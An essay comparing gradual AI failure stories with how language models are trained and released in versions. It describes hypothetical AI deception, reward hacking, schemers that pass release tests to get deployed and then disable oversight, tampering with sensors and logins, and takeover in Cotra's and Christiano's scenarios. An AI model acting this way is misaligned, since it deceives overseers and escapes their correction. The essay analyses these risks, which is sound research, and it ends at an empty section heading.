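# Versioned training, continual learning and selection pressure in gradual AI failure stories

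## What the 2019–2021 stories say, and how language models are trained and released

In a gradual failure story, people lose control of artificial intelligence through many small steps, sometimes with a sudden collapse at the end. The older picture of an AI catastrophe has one very capable system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. The researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote the best-known gradual stories between 2019 and 2021. Nobody in these stories sets out to build a dangerous machine. Companies, governments and households adopt AI systems because they get good results, and the systems with the best results spread furthest. Over some years, the results people can measure diverge from the ones they wanted.

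The stories depend on selection pressure, the tendency of a process to keep and spread some traits of AI systems because of the results those traits bring. Researchers disagree about how much selection pressure acts on today's AI. Developers train the leading language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) mostly before release, then sell them as fixed versions. If a fixed version gives a customer ruinous investment advice, the model does not change as a result. It therefore matters where in each story real-world results change the systems, and Christiano and Critch put that step in different places.

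### Trial and error: Christiano in 2019

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, which he expects to interact in practice. Part I is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him, see which ones work, and do more of those. This method doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows which attempts succeeded. The helper has to understand why the help would lead to a good outcome. Machine learning can search an enormous number of strategies, so it improves tasks like persuasion a lot and tasks like helping Bob think much less.

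When people can't measure a goal directly, they settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want: reported crimes for crime, reported life satisfaction for a good life, profit for value delivered to customers. The proxies work for a while, but eventually improving them no longer advances the goals. Law enforcement reduces complaints by hiding its failures and creating a false sense of security. Companies raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors who hoped to change the world with their money are surrounded by advisers who only make them think they have. People notice some of these problems and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc bans. As the arrangement gets more complicated, finding fixes becomes too hard for human reasoning, and that work also goes to systems refined by trial and error against something measurable. Christiano calls this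 ending "going out with a whimper" and suspects there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states may slow down sharply, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

In Part I, someone tries a strategy, measures the results and keeps what works. Christiano describes this trial and error in general terms and does not tie it to any one training method.

Part II concerns influence-seeking, which is behaviour that gains or keeps power over future events, whatever final goal it serves. Christiano's everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He describes training as a search through a vast number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) that refines those scoring well on the training objective. Some of these policies may seek influence. One that understands its situation well enough will score well, because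 doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Its score then can't be used to distinguish it from a policy that simply pursues the intended goal.

Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that training would often produce one. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, so it may arrive at a policy that roughly does the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve a policy's score. He does not take much comfort from this, because a more capable policy with an imperfect grasp of the goal could gain as much in score from slightly more influence-seeking as from a slightly better grasp. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default. He also states that this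 concern does not depend on the details of modern training, since a training algorithm could do the trial and error, or engineers could do it by adjusting an automated company by hand.

For a long time after deployment, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful, earn money for their owners and give reasonable-looking advice. Occasionally there is a serious failure, such as an automated corporation disappearing with the money. If people respond by giving more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures. Christiano also sketches a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated institution ignores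 it.

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes two kinds of selection. During training, policies are selected by score. After deployment, people give more responsibility to systems that have served them well. Only the second is outcome-based selection, meaning selection by what happens after deployment (user approval, retention, profit) rather than by scores on tasks the developer built. A commenter who later returned to the essay found it too vague to learn much from. The passage about the cascade leaves out what the automated systems are doing and whether they would need control of armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent. The complaint seems fair, and it also applies to selection, because Christiano describes the selection pressure in some detail but hardly describes the mechanism through which it would act.

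### Judging by results: Christiano in 2021

In April 2021 Christiano published a second, much more concrete story about an outer alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue the objective people trained them on, but that objective is wrong. He presented it as a somewhat unlikely variant in which getting AI systems to do what people intend is harder than he expected, society copes better than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

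People start using machine learning to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, to invest money and to design drones. At first they can look at a proposed factory and judge whether the design is good. As things speed up, they lose that ability and rely on results, such as whether the products sell, whether the investment adviser makes the number in the account go up, and whether the cities survive in the war games.

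At this step the world shapes the systems, and Christiano explains it through examples of failures. An adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports a strong quarter without the revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look fine. People fix each of these by changing the reward, the numerical signal that training pushes a system to increase. The adviser gets a large negative reward if the client eventually discovers the fraud, the factory is scored on the corrected audit figure with an added penalty, and satellites check on the city. The systems learn to treat early indicators, such as this month's balance, as clues to the real target, which includes nothing looking suspicious next year.

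People then apply the same fix to the whole economy. When untraceable drones threaten to make theft and kidnapping easy, new rules and many more cameras link each attack to someone who can be held responsible, and the harm is factored into the reward of every AI system that might cause it. The fix works, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have, but they can no longer follow how this is done. AI systems build the sensors, run the audits and maintain the machinery that looks for trouble. People keep training AI watchdogs, but those trained to be suspicious always report problems they cannot demonstrate, while less suspicious ones report that all is well, and the public stops reacting to the warnings. Eventually, machines seize or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with permanent good news, and kill or disempower anyone who would interfere, while every indicator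 reads perfect.

This story links outcomes to systems more closely than any other in the group, because discoveries people make months later become reward. Christiano does not specify whether the penalty changes the adviser that bought into the scheme or is used to train its successor.

### Competition among firms: the Production Web

Critch had published his own scenario a week earlier, on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process that tends to play out regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different moments.

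The scenario, which he calls the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies build it into "management assistants", software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. Firms that automate little fall behind, so others automate too. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, until together they need nothing from any company outside the web. One of them develops an engineering version of the assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all human staff, who leave with generous severance.

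The companies produce large amounts of cheap goods, and antitrust law focuses on consumer welfare, so it is very hard to argue in court that the companies do harm. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' objectives do not include human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

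Critch then retells the story with different actors. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, while countries with loose rules boom and stricter ones loosen theirs or lose significance. In a fast version, self-running organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the earth with factories in the second year. The ending stays the same because, he argues, competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that removes slower processes, including people, no matter who runs the faster ones.

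Results affect the AI systems in Critch's story quite differently from those in Christiano's 2021 story. Each company's objective looks roughly like maximising production, but the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early in the boom to yield productive business practices. Critch doesn't describe penalties changing those parameters afterwards, and the market acts on the firms instead. The engineering assistant does upgrade the software, and in the fast version the organisations rent computing power to experiment with better bargaining methods, but Critch mentions no upgrade that corrects the objectives.

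A reviewer who otherwise admired Critch's post objected that it assumes a significant part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back. This is probably the strongest objection on the question of selection, because competition isn't selecting a firm that can survive while slow to change.

### What varies, what passes on, what succeeds

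Biologists test whether selection can operate using three conditions, to which Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary and then offers two formulations of his own, so it is better to treat it as a working test than a definitive one.

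Lewontin's conditions for selection don't refer to genes. He notes that inheritance can be cultural and that resources don't have to be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Because the conditions are so general, we can also ask whether firms and software meet them.

| Story | What varies | How traits pass on | What counts as success |
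|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, Part I | Strategies for raising a measured number | People or programs repeat and copy what worked | A better reading on the proxy |
| Christiano 2019, Part II | Policies that training comes across | Each training step starts from the policy before it | Training score; after deployment, trust and responsibility |
| Christiano 2021 | Plans, and the systems that choose them | Training on rewards that include late discoveries | Outcomes that people still judge good in hindsight |
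| Critch's Production Web | Firms, by how far they have automated | Firms adopt and upgrade the software | Speed, output and survival in the market |

The Production Web fits the conditions for selection most easily, provided they are applied to firms. Firms differ, the automated ones outgrow the rest, and laggards copy them, which is a form of cultural inheritance. It is much less clear that the market selects among objectives. For that, the firms' software would have to have different objectives, and the difference would have to affect sales. If every firm licenses nearly the same assistant, competition spreads automation, and the software's objectives spread with it without being selected for. Critch's story does include rival vendors and variants of the algorithm, so some variation exists, but no firm in it fails because its software gave too much weight to people.

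Christiano's 2021 story hardly depends on a population of competing advisers, since a penalty can correct one adviser while all its rivals stay in business. Strictly speaking, this is learning rather than natural selection, but it is selection pressure in the broad sense because the process keeps habits that bring good-looking results and weakens the others.

Part II of the 2019 story has two entries under success, and they can conflict. Lewontin gives a biological example in the mould Aspergillus, where an abnormal particle crowds out the normal kind within the shared cytoplasm, but a mould with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among organisms works against it. Training could likewise favour a trait that buyers reject, or the reverse, so anyone who claims that selection favours some trait in AI systems has to say at which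 level. Lewontin also complained that biologists had much theory about selection above and below the individual organism but almost no direct verification of it. Similarly, one can fill in the table for each AI story without establishing how strong the selection is, or whether it happens at all.

### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. After months of this, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but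 it is not yet a good assistant, because it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, for example written demonstrations of good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model produces answers or carries out tasks, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more probable. The score can come from people, though seldom directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. In the usual form the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

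1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers get equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50 per cent. If the first leads by 2, the chance is about 88 per cent. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more answers than any team of raters could read. For code and mathematics, a program can score answers by running tests or checking the final result. All these scores are proxies in Christiano's sense, and a model can learn to raise them in ways its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

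During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. It picks one, tests it, freezes the weights and runs many identical copies for its customers. A frozen model still responds to what a user types because it reads the conversation so far before each answer. The developer can also change the instructions, tools or stored notes that surround the model. Neither process changes the weights. Later the developer replaces the model with another version, which may start from a new pretraining run or from an existing checkpoint. This process of training a model before release, freezing it and later replacing it is called versioned training.

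### Three loops

Results can get back into such a system by three routes, which differ in speed and in what they change.

The fastest learning happens within a training run. The model acts and gets a score, and training adjusts the weights. This cycle repeats many times, usually before any customer sees the model. It loosely meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because answers vary, reward makes some kinds more probable, and the weights carry the change into the next round. However, there is only one line of weights, not a population of competing models. What training reinforces depends on where the score comes from. If the developer wrote the tasks and the tests, what happens to customers afterwards doesn't affect the score.

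Developers and customers choose among versions as whole models. A developer releases one of several candidates, perhaps after a release review or an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Customers choose between rival products and between old and new versions. The next version may be built from the chosen model's weights, or only from the data and methods that produced them.

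Continual learning is lasting learning by a deployed system from its own experience, whether it stores what it learned in weights or in text memory. An online update is the fastest form that changes the weights. The developer, or an automatic process, updates a deployed model's weights from new deployment data within hours or days. Versioned training does not include online updates.

The loops can also feed one another. Users rate answers, abandon a product or come back to it, and the developer may use records of this behavior to train or choose the next model. A model with frozen weights can be part of this user-feedback loop.

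The stories also differ in which of these loops they involve. Influence-seeking in the 2019 story can arise within a training run, before the model is deployed. The Production Web depends on a choice among firms, which resembles a choice among model versions. Christiano's 2021 story could involve any of the loops, and the effect on the adviser that buys into a Ponzi scheme depends on which one operates. The developer could include old fraud cases in the training run, so that the adviser learns to avoid such schemes before it handles any money. Clients who lost money could leave for a rival, and the developer could withdraw the version that failed them. Or the developer could penalize the adviser by updating its weights while it is in use, on the day the fraud comes to light. In the story, the fraud comes to light several months after the purchase. A developer that replaces its models often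 may have retired the adviser by then, in which case the penalty can only shape a successor that never bought into the scheme.

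## The view that releasing models in versions breaks the link to outcomes

An AI adviser with frozen weights does not change in response to its results, whether it makes its client rich or ruins them. This supports a strong case that versioned training removes most of the selection the gradual failure stories rely on. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich and the technologist Eric Drexler have defended large parts of this case, mostly against the claim that AI will evolve selfishness as animals did. None of them bases the argument on release schedules, so some of the steps are a reconstruction.

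### From a frozen model to its successor

Suppose a developer runs a hundred thousand copies of one model. One copy manages a pension fund so well that the trustees give it a second fund, while another drafts birthday invitations. Both have the same weights and will keep them until the developer withdraws the version. If the trustees recommend the model to friends and the developer sells another thousand copies, those copies will have the same weights too. More copies will be in use, but the share of copies with any given trait won't have changed.

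Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, makes much the same point about deception. If a moth's wing pattern fools birds, the genes for it become more common. For a deployed language model, he writes, "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully" it deceives anyone. This is true of copies of a single version, but it seems too strong as a claim about whole versions, because a model that flatters its users may stay on sale longer than one that annoys them.

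People also build the successor. As Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, put it, GPT-4 does not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), lists what developers select instead: weights that reduce error on training tasks, network designs, training procedures and datasets. A system's own persistence is not on the list. If the developer begins a new pretraining run, the clients and money that the old copies gathered have no direct route into it. If it begins from an old checkpoint, the weights do pass on, but they are the weights from before release, and nothing the copies did in the world has altered them. (The point about checkpoints is part of the reconstruction.)

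Outcomes can still influence later versions through the training recipe, since a developer whose model sells well will probably keep the method that produced it. The argument therefore requires selection among recipes to be weak, which it may be if there are few releases. Boudry and Friederich do not count releases. The closest support is Boudry's remark in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. A developer that released a new version every month would need more than eighty years to release a thousand. But Boudry offers no calculation for the "thousands", and he is describing selection that nobody steers.

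Finally, developers choose what goes into training and can refuse to release the result. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares developers to breeders who control their animals' environment, because developers choose the pretraining text and design the rewards used in later training. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry later wrote that AI companies already respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases.

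Together, these steps leave little to sustain an influence-seeking trait. It gets no benefit from the influence that individual copies gain, and at every release it has to get past people who are looking for it.

However, this argument depends on the weights staying frozen after release. Drexler also describes fleet learning, in which many deployed copies share weight updates drawn from their pooled experience, so success in the field does change the weights. He expects such a fleet to accumulate knowledge without acquiring a drive to preserve itself, but he bases this on what developers optimise for, not on versions being frozen.

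### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces could make the most influential AI agents selfish. They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Dog breeding can satisfy them too, yet many dogs are meek and obedient. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich think matters most for predicting which traits will result.

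Boudry and Friederich take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In standard cases of evolution in the wild, a population changes in small steps and offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI developers borrow ideas from rival products, redesign large parts of a system at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Each of these differences makes AI development less Darwinian, and Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the foresight of the people doing the selecting.

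Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and owners often kill dogs that attack people. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as incompletely domesticated. By this test today's models are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. But as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army that selected its AI systems for lethality would also have domesticated them.

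They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money would probably become selfish. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios in which people control reproduction and "ecosystem" scenarios in which nobody does. They think ecosystem scenarios are closer than Boudry does. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer, though they add that evolution did not produce this ability. Selection also could not act on exact copies of frozen weights, so an escaped model would need some source of heritable variation before an ecosystem scenario could begin.

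### Gradient descent and evolution

Several writers think evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce, because gradient descent changes the weights directly, while breeders have to wait for a useful mutation or a promising litter.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives the most detailed argument for this view. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities start to grow much faster than its training was improving them, as human abilities outpaced genetic evolution once culture took hold. Pope traces the human case to a peculiarity of evolution. What an animal learns over its life is lost when it dies, leaving only a slight shift in the genes of the species. If a brain makes two updates a second over a twenty-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth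 of what they had learned, culture advanced roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope argues that a developer could repeat this only by building a learner whose objective left out human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the process supervising it, and letting it run unmonitored. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run that they control.

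Pope does not discuss customers choosing among models, so the essay supports the frozen-weights case only indirectly. Evolution could shape behaviour only through survival and reproduction, so it could favour any trait that helped with either. A developer can correct a model's behaviour directly and repeatedly, without waiting to see which models succeed. Drexler notes that a failed organism is simply eliminated, whereas a failed intermediate state in gradient descent still helps show which way to adjust the weights. The LessWrong essay argues that this should make training better than breeding at removing unwanted habits, such as a dog's attacks on strangers. The AI researcher Nora Belrose goes further and thinks that being able to run a gradient-based optimiser on a neural network at essentially no cost is enough for good-enough alignment, meaning systems that do roughly what people intend.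 *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a much more pessimistic reply to their joint essay, reports that the essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

But gradient descent is efficient at producing whatever behaviour the score rewards. If a developer trains its next model on millions of user ratings, a single run may build in a habit that breeders would need many generations to establish. The small number of releases is then much less reassuring, because Boudry's thousands of generations apply to blind selection, whereas gradient descent is directed and fast.

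Pope concludes that once we understand why human abilities took off, and see that the mechanism is missing from AI development, we should no longer use evolution to forecast how fast AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that most arguments from historical precedent would fail this standard. Pope's conclusion does seem too broad, but he is right to ask whether the mechanism carries over, and the same question applies equally to comparisons with dogs.

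### Good behaviour before sophisticated behaviour

Christiano's reason for hope in *What failure looks like* was that gradual training might establish good behaviour before influence-seeking becomes advantageous. Versioned training could strengthen this protection, because the developer could test the established behaviour before release and frozen weights would stop deployment from weakening it. Christiano does not make this argument, since his essay does not discuss frozen versions.

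Developers may be training language models in the wrong order. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge of the world, including a lot about how people acquire power, before the developer starts to reward good conduct. The LessWrong essay suggests mixing the two stages so that a model is already fairly well aligned by the time it develops dangerous abilities. Starting each successor from a well-behaved checkpoint might have a similar effect.

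Even with the right order, Christiano expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. He also argued that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they have some advantage in knowledge over the systems seeking influence. The developer's power to reject a candidate is therefore much less useful once the model is capable enough to see through the tests.

### How far the comparison with breeding holds

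Breeders regularly get traits they did not intend. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that for most of history breeders knew nothing of the molecular basis of inheritance, and that new potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Müller and colleagues reply that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that tests of this behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia.

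The comparison with plant breeding is a good answer to the objection that selection becomes blind once the breeder stops understanding the underlying mechanisms. But it offers little reassurance, because a bad potato variety starts out in a few fields, whereas a developer can send the same model weights to all its customers in a day.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeders mostly changed traits like fur colour and the taste of milk, which didn't affect whether people could control the animal. Developers, however, select AI systems for intelligence, and people's control of animals depends on being more intelligent than they are. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond the best grandmasters, without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, in their joint paper, he and Friederich describe a chess program as having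 no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have such a conception.

A system with that kind of understanding might work out what its developers want and pretend to comply. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes a selfish motive for pretending, when selfishness is what the argument was supposed to explain. A Darwinian account would need the selfishness to build up over many generations without developers countering it at any stage. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but Christiano's influence-seeking policy can arise within a single training run, without any earlier generations. Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Their paper therefore doesn't address most of Part II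 of Christiano's 2019 story.

Another objection is that the market limits developers' control over which traits are selected, just as a breeder who sells puppies has to breed what buyers like, whatever the breeder would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, for example, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. They add that competition has this effect only if customers, regulators and courts actually reward safety. They also concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque, but they see no reason why either fact should favour selfishness.

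The condition is hard to meet. Passengers know when a plane has crashed and usually know which airline to blame, but in the gradual failure stories, customers cannot see the harm, or do not mind it, until late.

Müller and colleagues raise the commercial version of this worry, that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes should pull AI in different directions, as they did with dogs. He also argues that a company that tunes a model to hold people's attention is doing what tobacco companies did with cigarettes, so any harm comes from human profit-seeking and not from blind evolution.

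The first reply fails when buyers share a taste. Boudry's own example suggests they sometimes do, since he says pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems helpful to the point of sycophancy. The second reply is correct, but Part I of Christiano's story could still happen, because it doesn't require any product to want anything. Drexler, who also likens AI systems to domestic animals, accepts this. He thinks the main danger is evolution toward pleasing people, gives social media feeds tuned for engagement as an example, and refers readers to Christiano's 2019 essay.

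## The view that selection needs no continual learning

Freezing a model's weights stops it from learning from its own successes after release. There are two independent arguments that this protects people less than it seems to. The first is that training could produce an influence-seeking model before release, and its weights would not have to change afterwards. The second is that competition selects among products, firms and institutions, and could take control away from people even if no model ever changed.

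### Influence-seeking before release

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that an influence-seeking policy would score well in training, which comes before release. He thought it possible, though less likely, that developers would get influence-seeking behavior almost every time even if they made a concerted effort to avoid it.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano describes two ways this could happen. In the first, developers score a system by the measured results of its actions, and the system scores best by corrupting the measurements. Mild forms of this are flattering the evaluator and writing code that breaks the tests. An extreme form is replacing the software people use to log in to a server so that nobody can find out what happened there. In the second, the system ends up pursuing something unrelated to its score, such as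 survival, and performs well in training so that gradient descent doesn't change that goal.

The second route fits versioned training very well, because the model needs the good behaviour only until the developer freezes the weights. The first fits only partly, since a model can learn to flatter evaluators before release, but seizing control of its own scores makes most sense if someone is still scoring it. Christiano also expects training on outcomes to become more common as people understand less of what AI systems do. He called the scenarios fairly plausible, at "tens of percent", rather than very likely.

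Ajeya Cotra gave a much fuller account in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). An imaginary company, Magma, trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks from software to forecasting, with rewards based on human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and learns how its evaluators think. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks a deceptive answer gets more reward than an honest one. Training therefore pushes Alex to always look safe and to deceive people when that increases its reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game. This training takes place in a laboratory, where Alex has no direct access to the internet. Magma then deploys many copies to do scientific research, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes the best strategy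 for most goals Alex might have.

Magma keeps training Alex on the results of the deployed copies, so this only looks like a story about versioned training. Cotra states that training does not stop at deployment. She drew a sharp distinction between laboratory and deployment to simplify the story. She thought it more likely that developers would train large models continuously over many years, and that the most advanced systems would get most of their abilities from the experience of deployed predecessors.

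Suppose Magma froze the weights on release day instead. Alex would still deceive people, since it learned to do so in the laboratory. It would also still take over if it had a long-term goal of its own, because a model with frozen weights can act on its goals. If Alex only sought reward, it is harder to say what it would do once the rewards stopped. Cotra also expects Magma to respond to a failed attempt to seize control with a large negative reward, which would probably make Alex more patient and harder to read. That change clearly requires further training, so if the weights were frozen, it could only appear in the next version.

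Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumptions that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against takeover. She chose these assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a more general version of this reasoning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They define a cognitive pattern as any computation inside an AI that affects its actions, such as a circuit that makes the AI reach for trash when it detects some nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to it, and the pattern gains influence.

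"Influence" here means influence over the AI's own behaviour, which is quite different from Christiano's power over future events. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a rough way to measure it, which is to remove the pattern and see how much the AI's choices change:

influence = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the AI would grab the trash half the time without the pattern. If it grabs the trash 60 per cent of the time with the pattern, the pattern's influence is about 0.02. If training raises the rate to 90 per cent, the influence is about 0.51. Mallen and Shlegeris say that training has selected a pattern when its influence has risen in this way.

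The next step is to draw a graph of what a pattern's actions cause, ending in "this pattern has influence through deployment". In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. More reward leads to more influence, because training strengthens whatever produced the reward. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions expected to lead to some result X. To predict how well a motivation will do, one finds X on the graph and checks whether pursuing X would also cause the motivation to be selected.

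Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake, so that only wrong code passes it. An agent motivated to write correct code fails this test and loses reward. The motivation its developers intended is therefore not the fittest one, and a flawed reward always has this effect to some degree. In the model, three kinds of motivation could earn full marks:

- A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. It passes the faulty test because passing pays.
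- A schemer aims at something that being selected makes possible. If it wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it has to stay in use to make them, so it passes the faulty test too.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum, such as passing whatever tests there are and pleasing the reward model. It may include no long-term goal at all.

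Christiano's influence-seeker is closest to the schemer. All three behave the same way in training, but a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that they behave differently after release. A schemer would look for chances to disable oversight or steer the training of later models, whereas a kludge tuned to coding tasks probably wouldn't pursue strategies unlike anything it encountered in training.

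Developers also test models before release, and Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this. A developer can run what they call an honest test, credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, while a capable schemer refuses because it is trying to get deployed. Release testing could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers, which is a problem for Boudry and Friederich's expectation that developers will eliminate selfish models. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this is inevitable, because a schemer may fail to tell a test from a real opportunity, and developers may get better at inspecting models' internal workings.

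This argument doesn't require the weights to change after release. When asked about continual learning, the author replied that one could simply replace "influence through deployment" with influence at a particular time during deployment, and otherwise use the model as before. The follow-up is more cautious and predicts that AI motivations will change during deployment, particularly if AI systems gain better memory, continual learning and ways to communicate with each other, much as culture has shaped human motives beyond what our ancestors' environment selected for. So the model supports the claim that dangerous selection can happen without continual learning, but not the claim that continual learning would make little difference.

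### Whether designed tasks reward power

A company obsessed with growth gets bigger by gaining influence, but a model training on coding tasks normally gets no reward for acquiring money or allies, because the tasks contain neither. A model that seeks power in the world passes the same tests as one that merely favours passing tests, so both earn the same reward. Christiano's premise that influence-seeking policies would score well seems right, but they would score no better than policies that merely favour passing tests. Something other than the score therefore has to determine which of the two training produces.

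Mallen and Shlegeris accept this and call the other considerations "priors". Broad motivations have an advantage when training keeps presenting new kinds of task. If a model has no habit that fits a task but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens whichever motivation made it act on that knowledge, which will often be a general one. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough. Habits are also faster, since a schemer has to reason from its distant goal back to the current test.

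A counting argument seems to favour schemers over fitness-seekers, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter objected that counting arguments are invalid unless one also discusses which solutions neural networks tend to learn. We can infer little from the number of possible goals if training reaches some kinds much more easily than others. This is also a serious objection to Christiano's 2019 essay, which similarly argues that the intended goal is a narrow target.

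Training may also stop well short of the fittest behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some forms of reward hacking that would have earned reward, and so stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give pretraining an even larger role in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the character that developers bring out could matter more than which motivation would earn the highest score. This would weaken the case for expecting schemers, though a developer could still bring out the wrong character by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

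Better task design offers limited protection. Some training environments may reward gathering resources, so the habit spreads because it raises scores. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider process-based supervision, in which developers reward the steps a model takes instead of the outcome it reaches. This reduces the reward for getting results by any available means, but in their model it does not change the selection of schemers, because a schemer will satisfy whatever standard leads to deployment.

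The training argument therefore shows that a model could already be influence-seeking when it is released, but not that versioned training usually produces such models. That depends mostly on how neural networks generalise, which the release schedule does not affect.

### Selection among products, firms and institutions

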